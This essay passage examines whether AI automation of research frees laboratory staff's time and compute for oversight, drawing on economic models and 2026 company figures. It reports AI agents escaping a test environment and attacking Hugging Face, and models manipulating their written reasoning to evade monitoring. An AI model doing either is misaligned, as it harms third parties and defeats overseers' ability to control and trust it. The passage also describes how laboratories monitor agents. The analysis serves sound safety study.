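Focus helps a researcher who keeps the same projects. A laboratory may respond to cheap execution by starting more projects, and then the person in charge has more to watch. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the Research Team*, modelled this with a span of control, the amount of work that one leader can direct. A laboratory has a leader with a fixed stock of attention and members who carry out the research. The output of each project depends on the execution that goes into it and on the attention that it gets from the leader:

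project output = execution^β × (ability × attention)^(1 − β),

where β is a number between 0 and 1 and *ability* is the leader's judgement. The best the leader can do is to divide her attention in proportion to each project's execution.

In Fourie's model, AI takes over a growing share of execution tasks at a lower cost than team members. Each unit of research needs fewer members, but it also costs less, so the laboratory does more research. Fourie shows that team size can rise and then fall as AI improves, with at most one peak. With his benchmark values (β of 0.6 and an AI that does a task for a tenth of a member's cost), teams in a fully automatable field keep growing until AI does about 93% of the tasks.

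With those values in his equations, a unit of execution costs 55% of what it used to when AI does half the tasks. The laboratory buys about 4.5 times as much execution and employs 2.2 times as many members. The leader still has the same number of hours, so each unit of research gets a little over a fifth of the attention it used to. Automation frees none of her time because she never did the automated tasks. The members no longer do some tasks by hand, but the laboratory puts them to work on new projects.

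The leader in Fourie's model sets directions and evaluates results, which is close to oversight, but the model doesn't include members learning to evaluate. A real laboratory could promote some members to share the leader's work. It is doubtful that it could do so quickly if members have learned their judgement by executing research, a worry Fourie raises himself.

Fourie looked for the predicted change in team size in 36,186 preprints from 2,279 principal investigators. Up to the end of 2025, he found no detectable difference between investigators whose work AI could more easily take over and the others. He treats this as a baseline because social scientists' use of coding agents began to surge only in the last days of 2025. His central forecasts put the peak for fully automatable fields in 2027 or 2028. He also measures team size indirectly, by counting authors per paper, so a laboratory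 that ran twice as many projects with the same number of authors on each would look unchanged.

### When computing power runs short

Capability work takes research compute as well as researchers' time, because researchers test most of their ideas by training models. Research compute is the computing power that a laboratory uses for experiments rather than for serving customers. If it is scarce, another hour spent writing experiments may only add to the number waiting to run.

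In the extreme case, the researcher with 32 hours of capability work used to prepare 32 units of experiments a week, and her share of the cluster can run 48. Once AI makes her four times as fast, she can fill that share in 12 hours. More experiments would add nothing, so she does better to spend the other 28 hours on anything else with some value. If oversight is the only other option, it gets 70% of her 40-hour week, even if the laboratory gives it little weight and σ is high.

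Scarce compute also makes it more valuable to check for bugs before a training run starts. Catching one saves the whole run, which is worth more when others are waiting for the machines. The shortage doesn't give anyone a similar reason to check whether an agent has exceeded its permissions.

In practice, researchers have many other things to do with their 28 hours. *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (Forethought, 2025) reports the organisation's March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The researchers imagined a company where 30 digital copies replaced each employee and each copy thought 30 times as fast, increasing cognitive labour 900-fold. They guessed that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times faster. Most named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, and one said a backlog of experiments was already waiting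 for compute.

The interviewees also listed ways to get more out of each experiment. Researchers with time to spare could design experiments more carefully, watch them constantly and stop the unpromising ones early. They could test ideas on small models, where coding time tends to cost more than compute. Fine-tuning a finished model, or improving the instructions and tools around it, also takes little compute. The interviewees disagreed about how much these options would help. Some methods work only at large scale, and one researcher thought that people already choose experiments well. But an hour of capability work would clearly keep some value after the cluster was full, and researchers could spend their freed time on any of these options instead of oversight.

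Economists describe the disagreement with another elasticity of substitution, this time between research labour and research compute. Suppose the two start out equal and carry equal weight, and labour then becomes four times as productive while compute stays fixed. Total research effort rises 1.6-fold at an elasticity of 0.5, and no amount of labour could more than double it. At an elasticity of 2.58, effort rises 2.3-fold and can keep rising without limit as labour increases.

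*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. In the first version of its model, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with a 2.58% rise in compute per employee. A response this large implies that the two are substitutes, meaning that firms find it easy to use compute in place of people.

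Another estimate uses the number of experiments near the scale of the best current models instead of raw computing power. Those models have grown so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even as the price of computing power fell. With this measure, the estimated elasticity drops to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

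Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, one for each firm and year. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to all four firms in every year. The estimates don't depend on the level of the ratio, but both could be wrong if it changed over the decade. The second is especially fragile, because holding the ratio constant amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a firm could run never changed.

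A year later, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill co-authored, described these findings as inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. That is far from the ratio of one to three, even allowing for different definitions, and it shows how little outsiders know about the basic quantities. They ask laboratories to publish what they spend on compute for experiments, by area and over time. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill added that they did not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck, including experiments, overwhelming.

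Others expect labour to replace compute fairly easily. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calls the shortage of compute the best objection to a runaway acceleration in AI software, but argues that inputs are probably easier to substitute for each other in AI research than in the industries economists usually take their estimates from. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth in its model if task automation advances fast enough. If these papers are right, hours of capability work will remain valuable, and a shortage of compute will push few people towards oversight.

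Duplication could still limit the value of extra hours spent on capability development. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that two research teams can do the same work, and that the second copy of an idea is mostly worthless. If progress grows with the square root of research effort, for example, four times the effort brings only twice the progress. Duplication may also limit oversight, since two people who read the same change will often miss the same mistake, but this matters little while a laboratory's agents produce thousands of changes that nobody has read.

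A company that can buy more machines has even less reason to shift researchers' time towards oversight. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, while staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. At those rates, compute per employee would rise. A queue for compute would form only if agents increased the number or size of experiments people want to run faster than compute per employee grew.

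### What developers did when coding became cheaper

The best field evidence on how people rearrange their work comes from open-source software. In 2022 GitHub launched Copilot, a tool that suggests code while a programmer types, and gave free access to maintainers of highly ranked projects. Manuel Hoffmann and colleagues compared developers just above and just below the cut-off for free access, who should otherwise have been similar. According to MIT Sloan, they followed 187,000 developers from a year before the launch to two years after it. Those with access reduced their project management activities by 24.9% and did more coding. Hoffmann said in GitHub's *Inside the research* that the effects were strongest in the first year.

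The two-task model produces this pattern when σ is above 1. AI made coding faster, and developers shifted towards coding instead of using the saved time for the rest of the job. Project management resembles oversight in that the tool did not speed it up directly, and somebody had to do it for the project to run well.

The study offers limited evidence about AI laboratories in 2026. Copilot completed code but could not carry out a task by itself, so it produced no stream of finished work for someone to check. The data also record activities on GitHub rather than hours, so a developer who writes code faster will show more coding activity in the same time. That alone would not explain the fall in project management.

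Many open-source developers also work on what they like. Gans (2026), in *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation*, shows that paid staff could do this too, because an employer who pays by the hour can require a minimum time on each task but cannot stop people from adding unpaid time to the tasks they enjoy. Researchers who like building things could then spend more time on it than would maximise output, and timesheets based on paid hours would not show the extra time. Employers might automate a task partly to stop people from spending too long on it.

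A 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, seemed to show highly skilled workers moving in the opposite direction, but MIT disowned it in May 2025, saying that it had no confidence in the data or the findings. The paper claimed that scientists at a large materials company had used AI to generate candidate materials and had shifted their own time towards judging them. That would have been close to ideal evidence for the hopeful argument, but the paper can't be used as evidence for either side, and any later work that relies on it has the same problem.

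A developer's career stage may also affect the response. Ye (2025), in *Task Efficiency and Signaling in the Age of GenAI*, studied open-source projects run by listed US companies around the launch of Copilot. Senior developers became more productive at coding, while junior developers created more valuable projects. Ye's explanation is that code no longer demonstrates a junior developer's ability when AI can write it, so juniors put their effort into creative work that still demonstrates it. If that is right, junior researchers will spend freed hours on oversight only where the people who decide on their promotion can see careful review.

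## Why a laboratory may choose capability work over oversight

Managers at a company decide which projects get people and computing power, how many people to employ and what each must deliver, so a researcher cannot simply choose to spend her freed hours on oversight. Managers therefore mostly set the weight that oversight gets in the two-task model, and economics gives a standard reason to expect them to set it lower than the public would want.

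### Who gains and who is harmed

A laboratory that counts only its own losses will check its agents too little, because some of the harm they can do is an externality, meaning that it falls on someone other than the decision-maker. A laboratory that moves an engineer from checking agents to training a better model can sell that model. If the unchecked agents then break into another company's systems, that company and its customers suffer much of the damage.

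Suppose each hour of oversight costs *v* in lost progress, and the expected harm from failures is *K*/*h* when the laboratory does *h* hours of oversight. The total loss to society, *vh* + *K*/*h*, is smallest when *h* = √(*K*/*v*). But the laboratory keeps only a share *g* of the value of progress and bears only a share *b* of the harm. It minimises *gvh* + *bK*/*h*, so it chooses

*h* = √(*b*/*g*) × √(*K*/*v*).

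A laboratory that keeps 60% of the gains and bears 15% of the harm does half as much oversight as society would want. If it bore 60% of the harm, it would do the amount society wants, even though outsiders would still bear the other 40%.

The argument depends on both *g*, the laboratory's share of the gain, and *b*, its share of the harm. Customers often get more from a better model than they pay for it, and rivals copy some of the ideas behind it, which lowers *g*. Competition raises *g*, because a laboratory that uses a slightly better model to win a customer from a rival counts the whole contract as a gain, while society gains only the slight improvement. The values of both shares are guesses, but *b* almost certainly falls as the harm grows, because a company can't pay more than it owns. A company worth $500 billion that causes $5 trillion of damage can pay for at most a tenth of it.

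### Racing a close rival

Even a laboratory that expected to suffer the full harm of any disaster might neglect safety if a rival were close behind. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows this with a model in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

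A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if the winner causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A rival's success is as good for a team as its own when *e* is 0, and as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it holds back, its average payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). It holds back as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ, which simplifies to

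*s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader chooses the highest safety level that satisfies this condition, or full safety if its lead, Δ, is larger than the enmity, *e*. With enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the rival halves that lead, the chance rises to 80%. The race adds this danger even though the most capable team wins in either case.

The paper's formulas also give the average risk before anyone knows how large the lead will be. The table assumes that capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

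| Number of teams | Enmity | Risk if teams know nobody's capability, including their own | Risk if teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

In the model, more teams and more enmity between them both raise the risk. So does knowing how capable everyone is, because a team that knows it has a close rival has a reason to cut safety. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI recently published how well its successive models predict text, hoping to help establish a shared measure. In the model, such a disclosure adds to the risk unless the teams use it to agree on limits.

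In this model, automation affects safety through the capability gap between teams. If AI tools add the same amount to every team's capability, the lead stays the same and so does the leader's safety, however many hours the tools free. If they multiply every team's capability by the same factor, the lead grows and the leader can choose more safety. If they help the followers most, the lead shrinks and safety falls. Which case applies is an empirical question and may change from year to year.

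Real laboratories compete repeatedly rather than in a single race. They release models every few months, learn from each other's failures and can negotiate. Some have also slowed down on their own. OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026, and says that this put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it couldn't tell whether other laboratories had comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks and, according to InfoCom, told TechCrunch that the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. Under the race model, a laboratory can slow down if it believes its lead is large enough, but the model gives no reason to expect long pauses without an agreement.

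In the race model, a laboratory can increase safety only by slowing down. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents a later model in which a laboratory divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers, so it can also expand safety research by serving customers less. A regulator tries to minimise the chance of catastrophe, subject to a limit on the services customers lose and a deadline for each new capability. Taking computing power from customers does not change when new capabilities arrive. If the computing power comes from capability research instead, they arrive later, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for better models.

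In the baseline version of Gan's model, if development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, shifting computing power from customers to safety research early on cuts the chance to 51%. If the initial chance is 25%, it falls to 14%. Of the rules Gan tested that also slowed capability research, the best lowered the risk by less than one further percentage point. These numbers depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research pays off, which nobody can check yet. They suggest that a laboratory could make development a good deal safer without falling behind in capabilities. But it would lose revenue, and it has to answer to investors, unlike the regulator in the model.

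### Why growing wealth could favour safety

Some economic models of growth reach a much more hopeful conclusion, that richer societies move scientists from making new products to making life safer. The classic example is Charles Jones's *Life and Growth* (2016), which Gan cites as a model of the choice between safety and consumption. As people become richer, they get less out of each additional purchase, but they need to be alive to enjoy what they buy. If the value of extra consumption falls fast enough, people spend a growing share of their income on safety.

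The result depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value as people consume more. Jones writes the benefit of a year of life as a constant plus *c*^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ), where *c* is consumption and a higher γ means a faster loss. Suppose someone would give up about 4% of her consumption this year to avoid a 1% chance of death. After her consumption doubles, she would give up about 9% to avoid the same risk if γ is 2, about 4.7% if γ is 1 (when the formula becomes a logarithm), and about 3.4% if γ is 0.5.

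*Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner and Trammell, 2024) applies similar reasoning to technologies that could destroy civilisation. In its model, faster growth leads people to sacrifice more for safety because extra consumption matters less to them and the future at stake is worth more. Risk can therefore rise at first and later fall. In an earlier paper, Aschenbrenner calls this interval a "time of perils", when people can build dangerous technologies but are not yet rich enough to want to spend much on safety. He also found that catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk grows quickly with the size of the economy and research has steeply diminishing returns. In the abstract of the 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

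The two kinds of model give different results because they describe different decision-makers. In the growth models, a planner chooses for the whole society and counts everyone's survival, while in the race model each team chooses for itself and fears that another will win. The models also differ in how wealth affects the choice. A person who already has plenty gains little from another dollar, but a company's shareholders value the second billion in profit about as much as the first. Winning in the race model is likewise worth as much to a rich team as to a poor one.

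In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's paper, a participant called Carl objected that fear of conquest or of falling behind a competitor can motivate dangerous technology however much people consume. This seems right as a criticism of using the growth models to predict what laboratories will do. The models are more useful as an argument about policy. If automation makes people richer, voters may want governments to require more safety, which would bind the laboratories even if their own incentives had not changed.

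### What a laboratory loses when oversight fails

Laboratories also have selfish reasons to pay for oversight. The most immediate is that capability research fails when its results are wrong, for example because of bugs in training code, so even a company that cares only about speed will do some checking.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that he expected progress to be "bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). OpenAI has relied on reading the reasoning its models write out as they work. Pachocki says this method is becoming less dependable because advanced models can manipulate that reasoning or finish complex tasks without writing any. A laboratory that can't tell what its models are doing may have to slow down to protect itself.

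An incident in July 2026 showed some of the consequences of inadequate oversight. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said the new safeguards took substantial engineering work and came at "great cost". Outside experts estimated that OpenAI spent $4 million to $15 million on computing power just to investigate the attack. OpenAI told reporters that the incident had made the safeguards more urgent, but that they were not a direct reaction to it.

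The new monitoring adds about 20% on average to the computing cost of the parts of training it covers. A laboratory would weigh that expense against the chance of another shutdown and any sales lost while a model's release is delayed. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it has held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra and that its stricter requirements slow releases. Customers who depend on its models could meanwhile go to a competitor.

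The threat of liability has the same effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general cites 80 incidents and a culture that puts growth and rapid model development ahead of safety. If the state wins, OpenAI will bear more of the harm its agents cause, which raises *b* and brings its interests closer to the public's.

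These incentives are strongest when a failure is quick, visible and easy to trace to one company. The attack on Hugging Face met all three conditions. The incentives are much weaker for a flaw that passes unnoticed into the next model and does harm years later, or for a disaster too large for any company to pay for. A laboratory acting in its own interest could therefore spend heavily on sandboxes and monitoring while neglecting the research that would make later models safe.

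### Fewer people instead of more free time

A laboratory could also use the hours that AI saves to cut staff. Suppose it employs 100 researchers and automation frees 12 hours of each 40-hour week, as in the earlier example. Work that took 4,000 hours a week now takes 2,800, which 70 people can do. If the laboratory lets the other 30 go, those who remain gain no free time. The amount of research stays the same, but fewer people understand it and each has more to review.

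Chan and colleagues warn that employing fewer researchers could reduce oversight capacity, and that a drastic cut could leave decisions about dangerous capabilities to a handful of people with few checks on them. For this reason, they recommend tracking the number and seniority of researchers. A falling headcount would be alarming, but a rising one is harder to interpret. If the laboratory had planned to grow from 100 researchers to 150, automation would let it do the planned work with 105. Its headcount would still rise, even though it had used all of the saved time to hire 45 fewer people.

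The available figures give no sign that automation has shrunk research teams at the leading laboratories. But most of the rapid staff growth that Cunningham and colleagues cite came before agents could do long tasks, so it is weak evidence about 2026. It also cannot show how many people the laboratories would have hired without AI.

In *The work now within reach*, OpenAI argues that growth should continue because cheaper work makes more projects worth doing. It cites its own researchers, who now run more experiments. OpenAI sells the agents that do this work, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but a laboratory with a backlog of ideas could well take on more projects.

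In one small case at OpenAI, automation changed a team's duties instead of reducing its staff. Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting. OpenAI reported that one team stopped its sessions and used the time to engineer other system improvements. These may have included some oversight tools, but OpenAI doesn't mention any.

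OpenAI's safety staff has shrunk at times for reasons unrelated to automation. In August, former employee Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that of some 30 people who had worked on the safety of AI as capable as humans, only about 16 remained. He said people had been giving up one by one as the company turned towards products. Two years later OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to a machine-written summary in OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). People may still spend as many hours on those duties, but outsiders will find it harder to tell without a separate team.

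### The promise of 20% of computing power

The best-documented test of a laboratory's priorities is a promise that OpenAI made in July 2023. It formed a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI said in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. The announcement lists Aschenbrenner, whose growth models predict that rich societies will spend more on safety, as a contributor.

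Six people familiar with the team's work said it never received anything close to that share (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). It got far less through the company's normal budget, which managers reviewed every quarter. They routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between reviews. The team published research on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

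Five of Kahn's sources said that the team's access to computing power got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned, but another said the team had struggled from the start. After the vote, Sutskever took no further part in running the team, and the sources said that nobody else on it had the standing to win arguments over computing power. Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people and reassigned its remaining members. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, but Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

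One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or a small amount at first and most of it at the end. The promise covered only computing power that OpenAI had already secured by July 2023. Suppose that was 100 units, and that the company's total then tripled every year. On the most generous reading, alignment research would get 20 units a year, which would be 20% of the total in the first year, 0.7% in the fourth, and 2% over all four years. At 5 units a year, the four-year share would be 0.5%.

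In 2024 five US senators asked whether OpenAI would keep its promise. The company replied that it would continue to allocate 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). Altman then wrote, in a post reproduced by NDTV, that the commitment was for "safety efforts across the entire company". This is a looser standard than the one in the 2023 announcement, which said that other teams would contribute but described the safety of existing products as separate work.

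A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share of computing power at around 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could in theory still meet the target. But the episode shows that a general promise does little to protect safety work when managers can reconsider its budget every quarter. It also shows that free time alone isn't enough, because more hours would have done little to help the team's 25 alignment staff with experiments they lacked the machines to run.

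### What OpenAI did with its GPUs in August 2026

Three years later, OpenAI published figures on how it redirected computing power when safety rules restricted one of its models. On 7 August 2026, the company confined Astra, its next flagship, to more secure research environments because of evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI reported that the number of GPUs (the chips used to train and run AI models) allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the following week. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline. The figures cover only the reinforcement-learning workloads that OpenAI analysed.

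These percentages suggest that, of every 100 GPUs in those workloads, about 25 were used for Astra-class models before the restriction and 75 for others. Afterwards, about 10 were used for Astra-class models and 87 for others, so the total fell by only about 2% (the GPU counts are rounded). Researchers found other uses for nearly all the computing power they could no longer use on Astra.

OpenAI concludes that computing power is flexible and that discussions of slowing AI development should consider where it will be used next. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* points out that the figures also show how little one safety restriction achieved, even inside a company that wanted it to work. That criticism is fair if the restriction was meant to slow research overall. But OpenAI had restricted Astra because of its possible hacking abilities,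 and moving work to less dangerous models may have addressed that concern well.

The figures don't show that capability work displaced safety work. OpenAI notes that most of the Astra computing power in its data between 20 July and 6 August went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements. The 59.2% drop came right after that period, so some of the work that disappeared may have been safety testing. OpenAI doesn't break down the work that replaced it. In August, in remarks quoted by the newsletter thezvi, Altman said the company had shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research and new monitoring systems, but he gave no amount.

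It is even harder to tell from GPU allocations how people spent their time. A manager can reassign a thousand chips to a different model in an afternoon, but a researcher who knows Astra's training code can't become an expert on another system that fast. Some of the most valuable oversight also uses hardly any computing power. An engineer could spend a week reading agents' code without affecting the allocation, while one person could start an experiment that occupies hundreds of GPUs.

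People's time and computing power can therefore move in different directions. In July, OpenAI's teams had to rebuild their workflows for the hardened research environment, and reinforcement-learning training fell sharply while they did so. A chart of GPU use shows that fall but not the hours spent on the rebuilding. In August, total GPU use in the analysed workloads hardly changed, and the people who had worked on Astra could have been reviewing agents, moving their experiments to other models, or both.

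## What laboratories report about their researchers' time

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published figures on how much of their own research AI now carries out. These figures are the best public evidence on premise 2, that freed hours stay with people who could oversee the work, and that those people use them to do so. But the figures mostly measure the AI's work, and neither company breaks down its researchers' hours by activity. OpenAI totals its agents' running time and cost, and Anthropic rates how much of its work Claude does.

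### OpenAI's count of agent time

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. OpenAI calculated this by converting its agents' total running time into eight-hour days. Before June, the agents' total was smaller than the human one. In *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, Jungco (2026) calculates that the ratio equals 24.8 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day, and warns that it doesn't mean researchers get 3.1 times as much done.

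Running time is a poor measure of the time an agent saves. If one agent takes 20 minutes to fix a bug that would have taken an engineer four hours, and another runs for ten hours on a script she could have written in one, the first adds about 0.04 agent-workdays to the count and the second adds 1.25, although the first saved her more time. Several agents may also run at once on parts of the same problem.

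The ratio does limit how closely researchers can watch their agents. If OpenAI's researchers spent all their time watching, they could give each hour of agent time about 19 minutes of attention, down from a full hour when the two totals were equal. A researcher who spent a quarter of her day checking would now have slightly less than five minutes for each agent-hour. That may be plenty for an agent waiting for a training run to finish, but far too little for one rewriting the training code.

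These are averages, and use of agents varies widely. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of computing a day on agents, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. ("Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.) If everyone in the top tenth uses at least $7,000 a day, they alone add at least $700 to the average per researcher, which is more than the median researcher uses in total. The typical researcher therefore probably runs fewer agents than the average of 3.1. A small group of heavy users may have gained most of the freed time, but they also have the most agent work to check.

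OpenAI's chart shows median use rising from near zero in February to roughly $150 a day in June and about $600 by late August. The programmer Simon Willison guesses that the steep climb from late July began when employees got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, part of the increase may reflect a more expensive model rather than more delegated work.

### More experiments, and frequent interventions

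The closest measure of researchers' time in OpenAI's report is the number of experiments they ran. In August, experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since the company began tracking them in January 2025. This is consistent with researchers spending their freed hours on more research, but it doesn't prove that they did. The company's computing power also grew a great deal, and a researcher with good agents may launch twice as many experiments without spending more time on them. Some of the experiments will also have been safety research.

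OpenAI also sorted the text its agents produced into the phases of Epoch AI's scheme. In January, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the text. This does not by itself show that people still do nearly all the planning, because a plan takes much less text than code. If an agent suggested a project's direction in one paragraph and then wrote 5,000 lines of code, planning would make up very little of its output.

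Agents still need a good deal of help. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person an estimated four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. The time estimates are for a person doing the work, so they can't be compared with the agents' running time.

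The length of the interventions matters for premise 2, but the percentage doesn't measure it. A researcher who intervenes in six tasks a week spends one hour on them if each intervention takes ten minutes, or 12 hours if each takes two hours. The share also covers only successful tasks. It leaves out the time of an engineer who spends a morning trying to rescue an agent's work and then throws it away, even though she has lost more time than one who corrects a task that ends well.

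Not every intervention is oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) calls the intervention rate the closest published proxy for whether staff understand what agents produce, but notes that it doesn't distinguish a person who has understood the code from one who has only noticed that the result was wrong. Under the definition used earlier, someone who intervenes by typing "that didn't work, try again" has exercised some control over the agent but very little oversight.

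OpenAI's clearest example of people being relieved of a task is technical support. People stopped coming to several teams' office hours, and over the same period researchers posted less in one of the main internal channels where they ask other teams for help. OpenAI knows of no other channel staffed by people that now handles those questions. Agents seem to have freed time for the specialists who used to answer them, and perhaps for the researchers who used to wait for a reply. But OpenAI describes only one use of that time, which is unspecified system improvements by one team.

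### What it means for Claude to "lead"

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index applies Epoch AI's scale. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", a person only supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, Mint reports, and more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above. None of it had reached level 5, so more than 64% was still done under close human direction. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, in The Business Times, gives a figure of 1% for March, which would mean that almost the entire rise took place within five months.

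Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages and other documents, and used AI to help rate them. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that laboratories have no standard method for such measurements and that having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work is risky. Work records may also make a task look more automated than it was if an engineer repairs an agent's mistakes without telling anyone.

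Even a perfect rating would not measure how many hours people had gained. Suppose a laboratory does 100 equally large pieces of work, and AI leads one of them. Agents then make new projects so easy to start that the laboratory adds 34 more pieces, all led by AI. AI now leads 35 out of 134, or 26%, although people still do everything they did before and have 34 new pieces to supervise. The index could therefore have risen from 1% to 26% without freeing any time. This case is extreme, and Anthropic has surely handed over some existing work too. But its staff estimated in 2025 that more than a quarter of their work with Claude would not otherwise have been done, so the amount of new work is unlikely to be trivial.

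Close direction at level 3 also takes more of a researcher's attention per task than supervision at level 4, so moving a task up a level should free some of her time. Some of that time may come from reduced oversight. As Bodkin and colleagues point out, level 4 requires a person to supervise, correct and approve the work, but not to understand it. A researcher could move her tasks from level 3 to level 4 just by reading less of what Claude writes before she approves it.

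In a post that Bodkin and colleagues cite, Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent, sets out several steps of AI adoption and places Anthropic on the third, "pushing toward 4". On the third step, people get involved in an automated process only when something seems to be wrong. On the fourth, Claude starts most of the agents. This is one employee's description, but it fits the index, and it implies that each agent gets less human time as the company runs more of them.

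### Who watches 30,000 agents

In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the internal platform that Anthropic's researchers and engineers use most. An automated monitor checked every action before an agent could carry it out. Mint reports that the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or a little over 21,000. A second system reads the agents' transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases go to people.

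Anthropic puts the flagged share at one or two transcripts per thousand, so the second system must read between 50 and 100 million transcripts a week. People then see about one in every one to two million of these through this channel. If a reviewer spent an eight-hour day on each of the 50 cases, the work would occupy ten people. This is little labour beside the work of 30,000 agents, but the number of cases would also be low if the automated systems worked well and the agents rarely misbehaved.

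Anthropic's researchers also oversee the agents they launch themselves, which probably takes much more time than the 50 cases do. The published figures don't show how much. They also can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays, because that number depends on both how many agents a company runs and how many people it employs.

Anthropic reported that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI R&D in the week of 13 to 20 July went to safety work. The share was about 12% in the part of the research that AI drove. The Business Times notes that these are conservative estimates, because Anthropic counted computing power as capability work when it helped safety and capabilities equally.

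If AI-driven research used a quarter of the computing power, for example, safety would have received about 4% of the rest. The difference may be partly because large training runs use a lot of computing power and count mostly as capability work. It is mildly encouraging about how Anthropic uses its agents, but it doesn't show how people divide their time, and Anthropic says that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power.

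Reports also differ on what the 6% covers. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes it as computing power for safety monitoring, while Mint and The Business Times describe it as safety work, a broader category that includes research. If it covers all safety work, the figure can't show even how much machine time goes to oversight. The sample also covers only one week in July, so it can't show whether the balance changed after that summer's incidents.

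### Hours that nobody publishes

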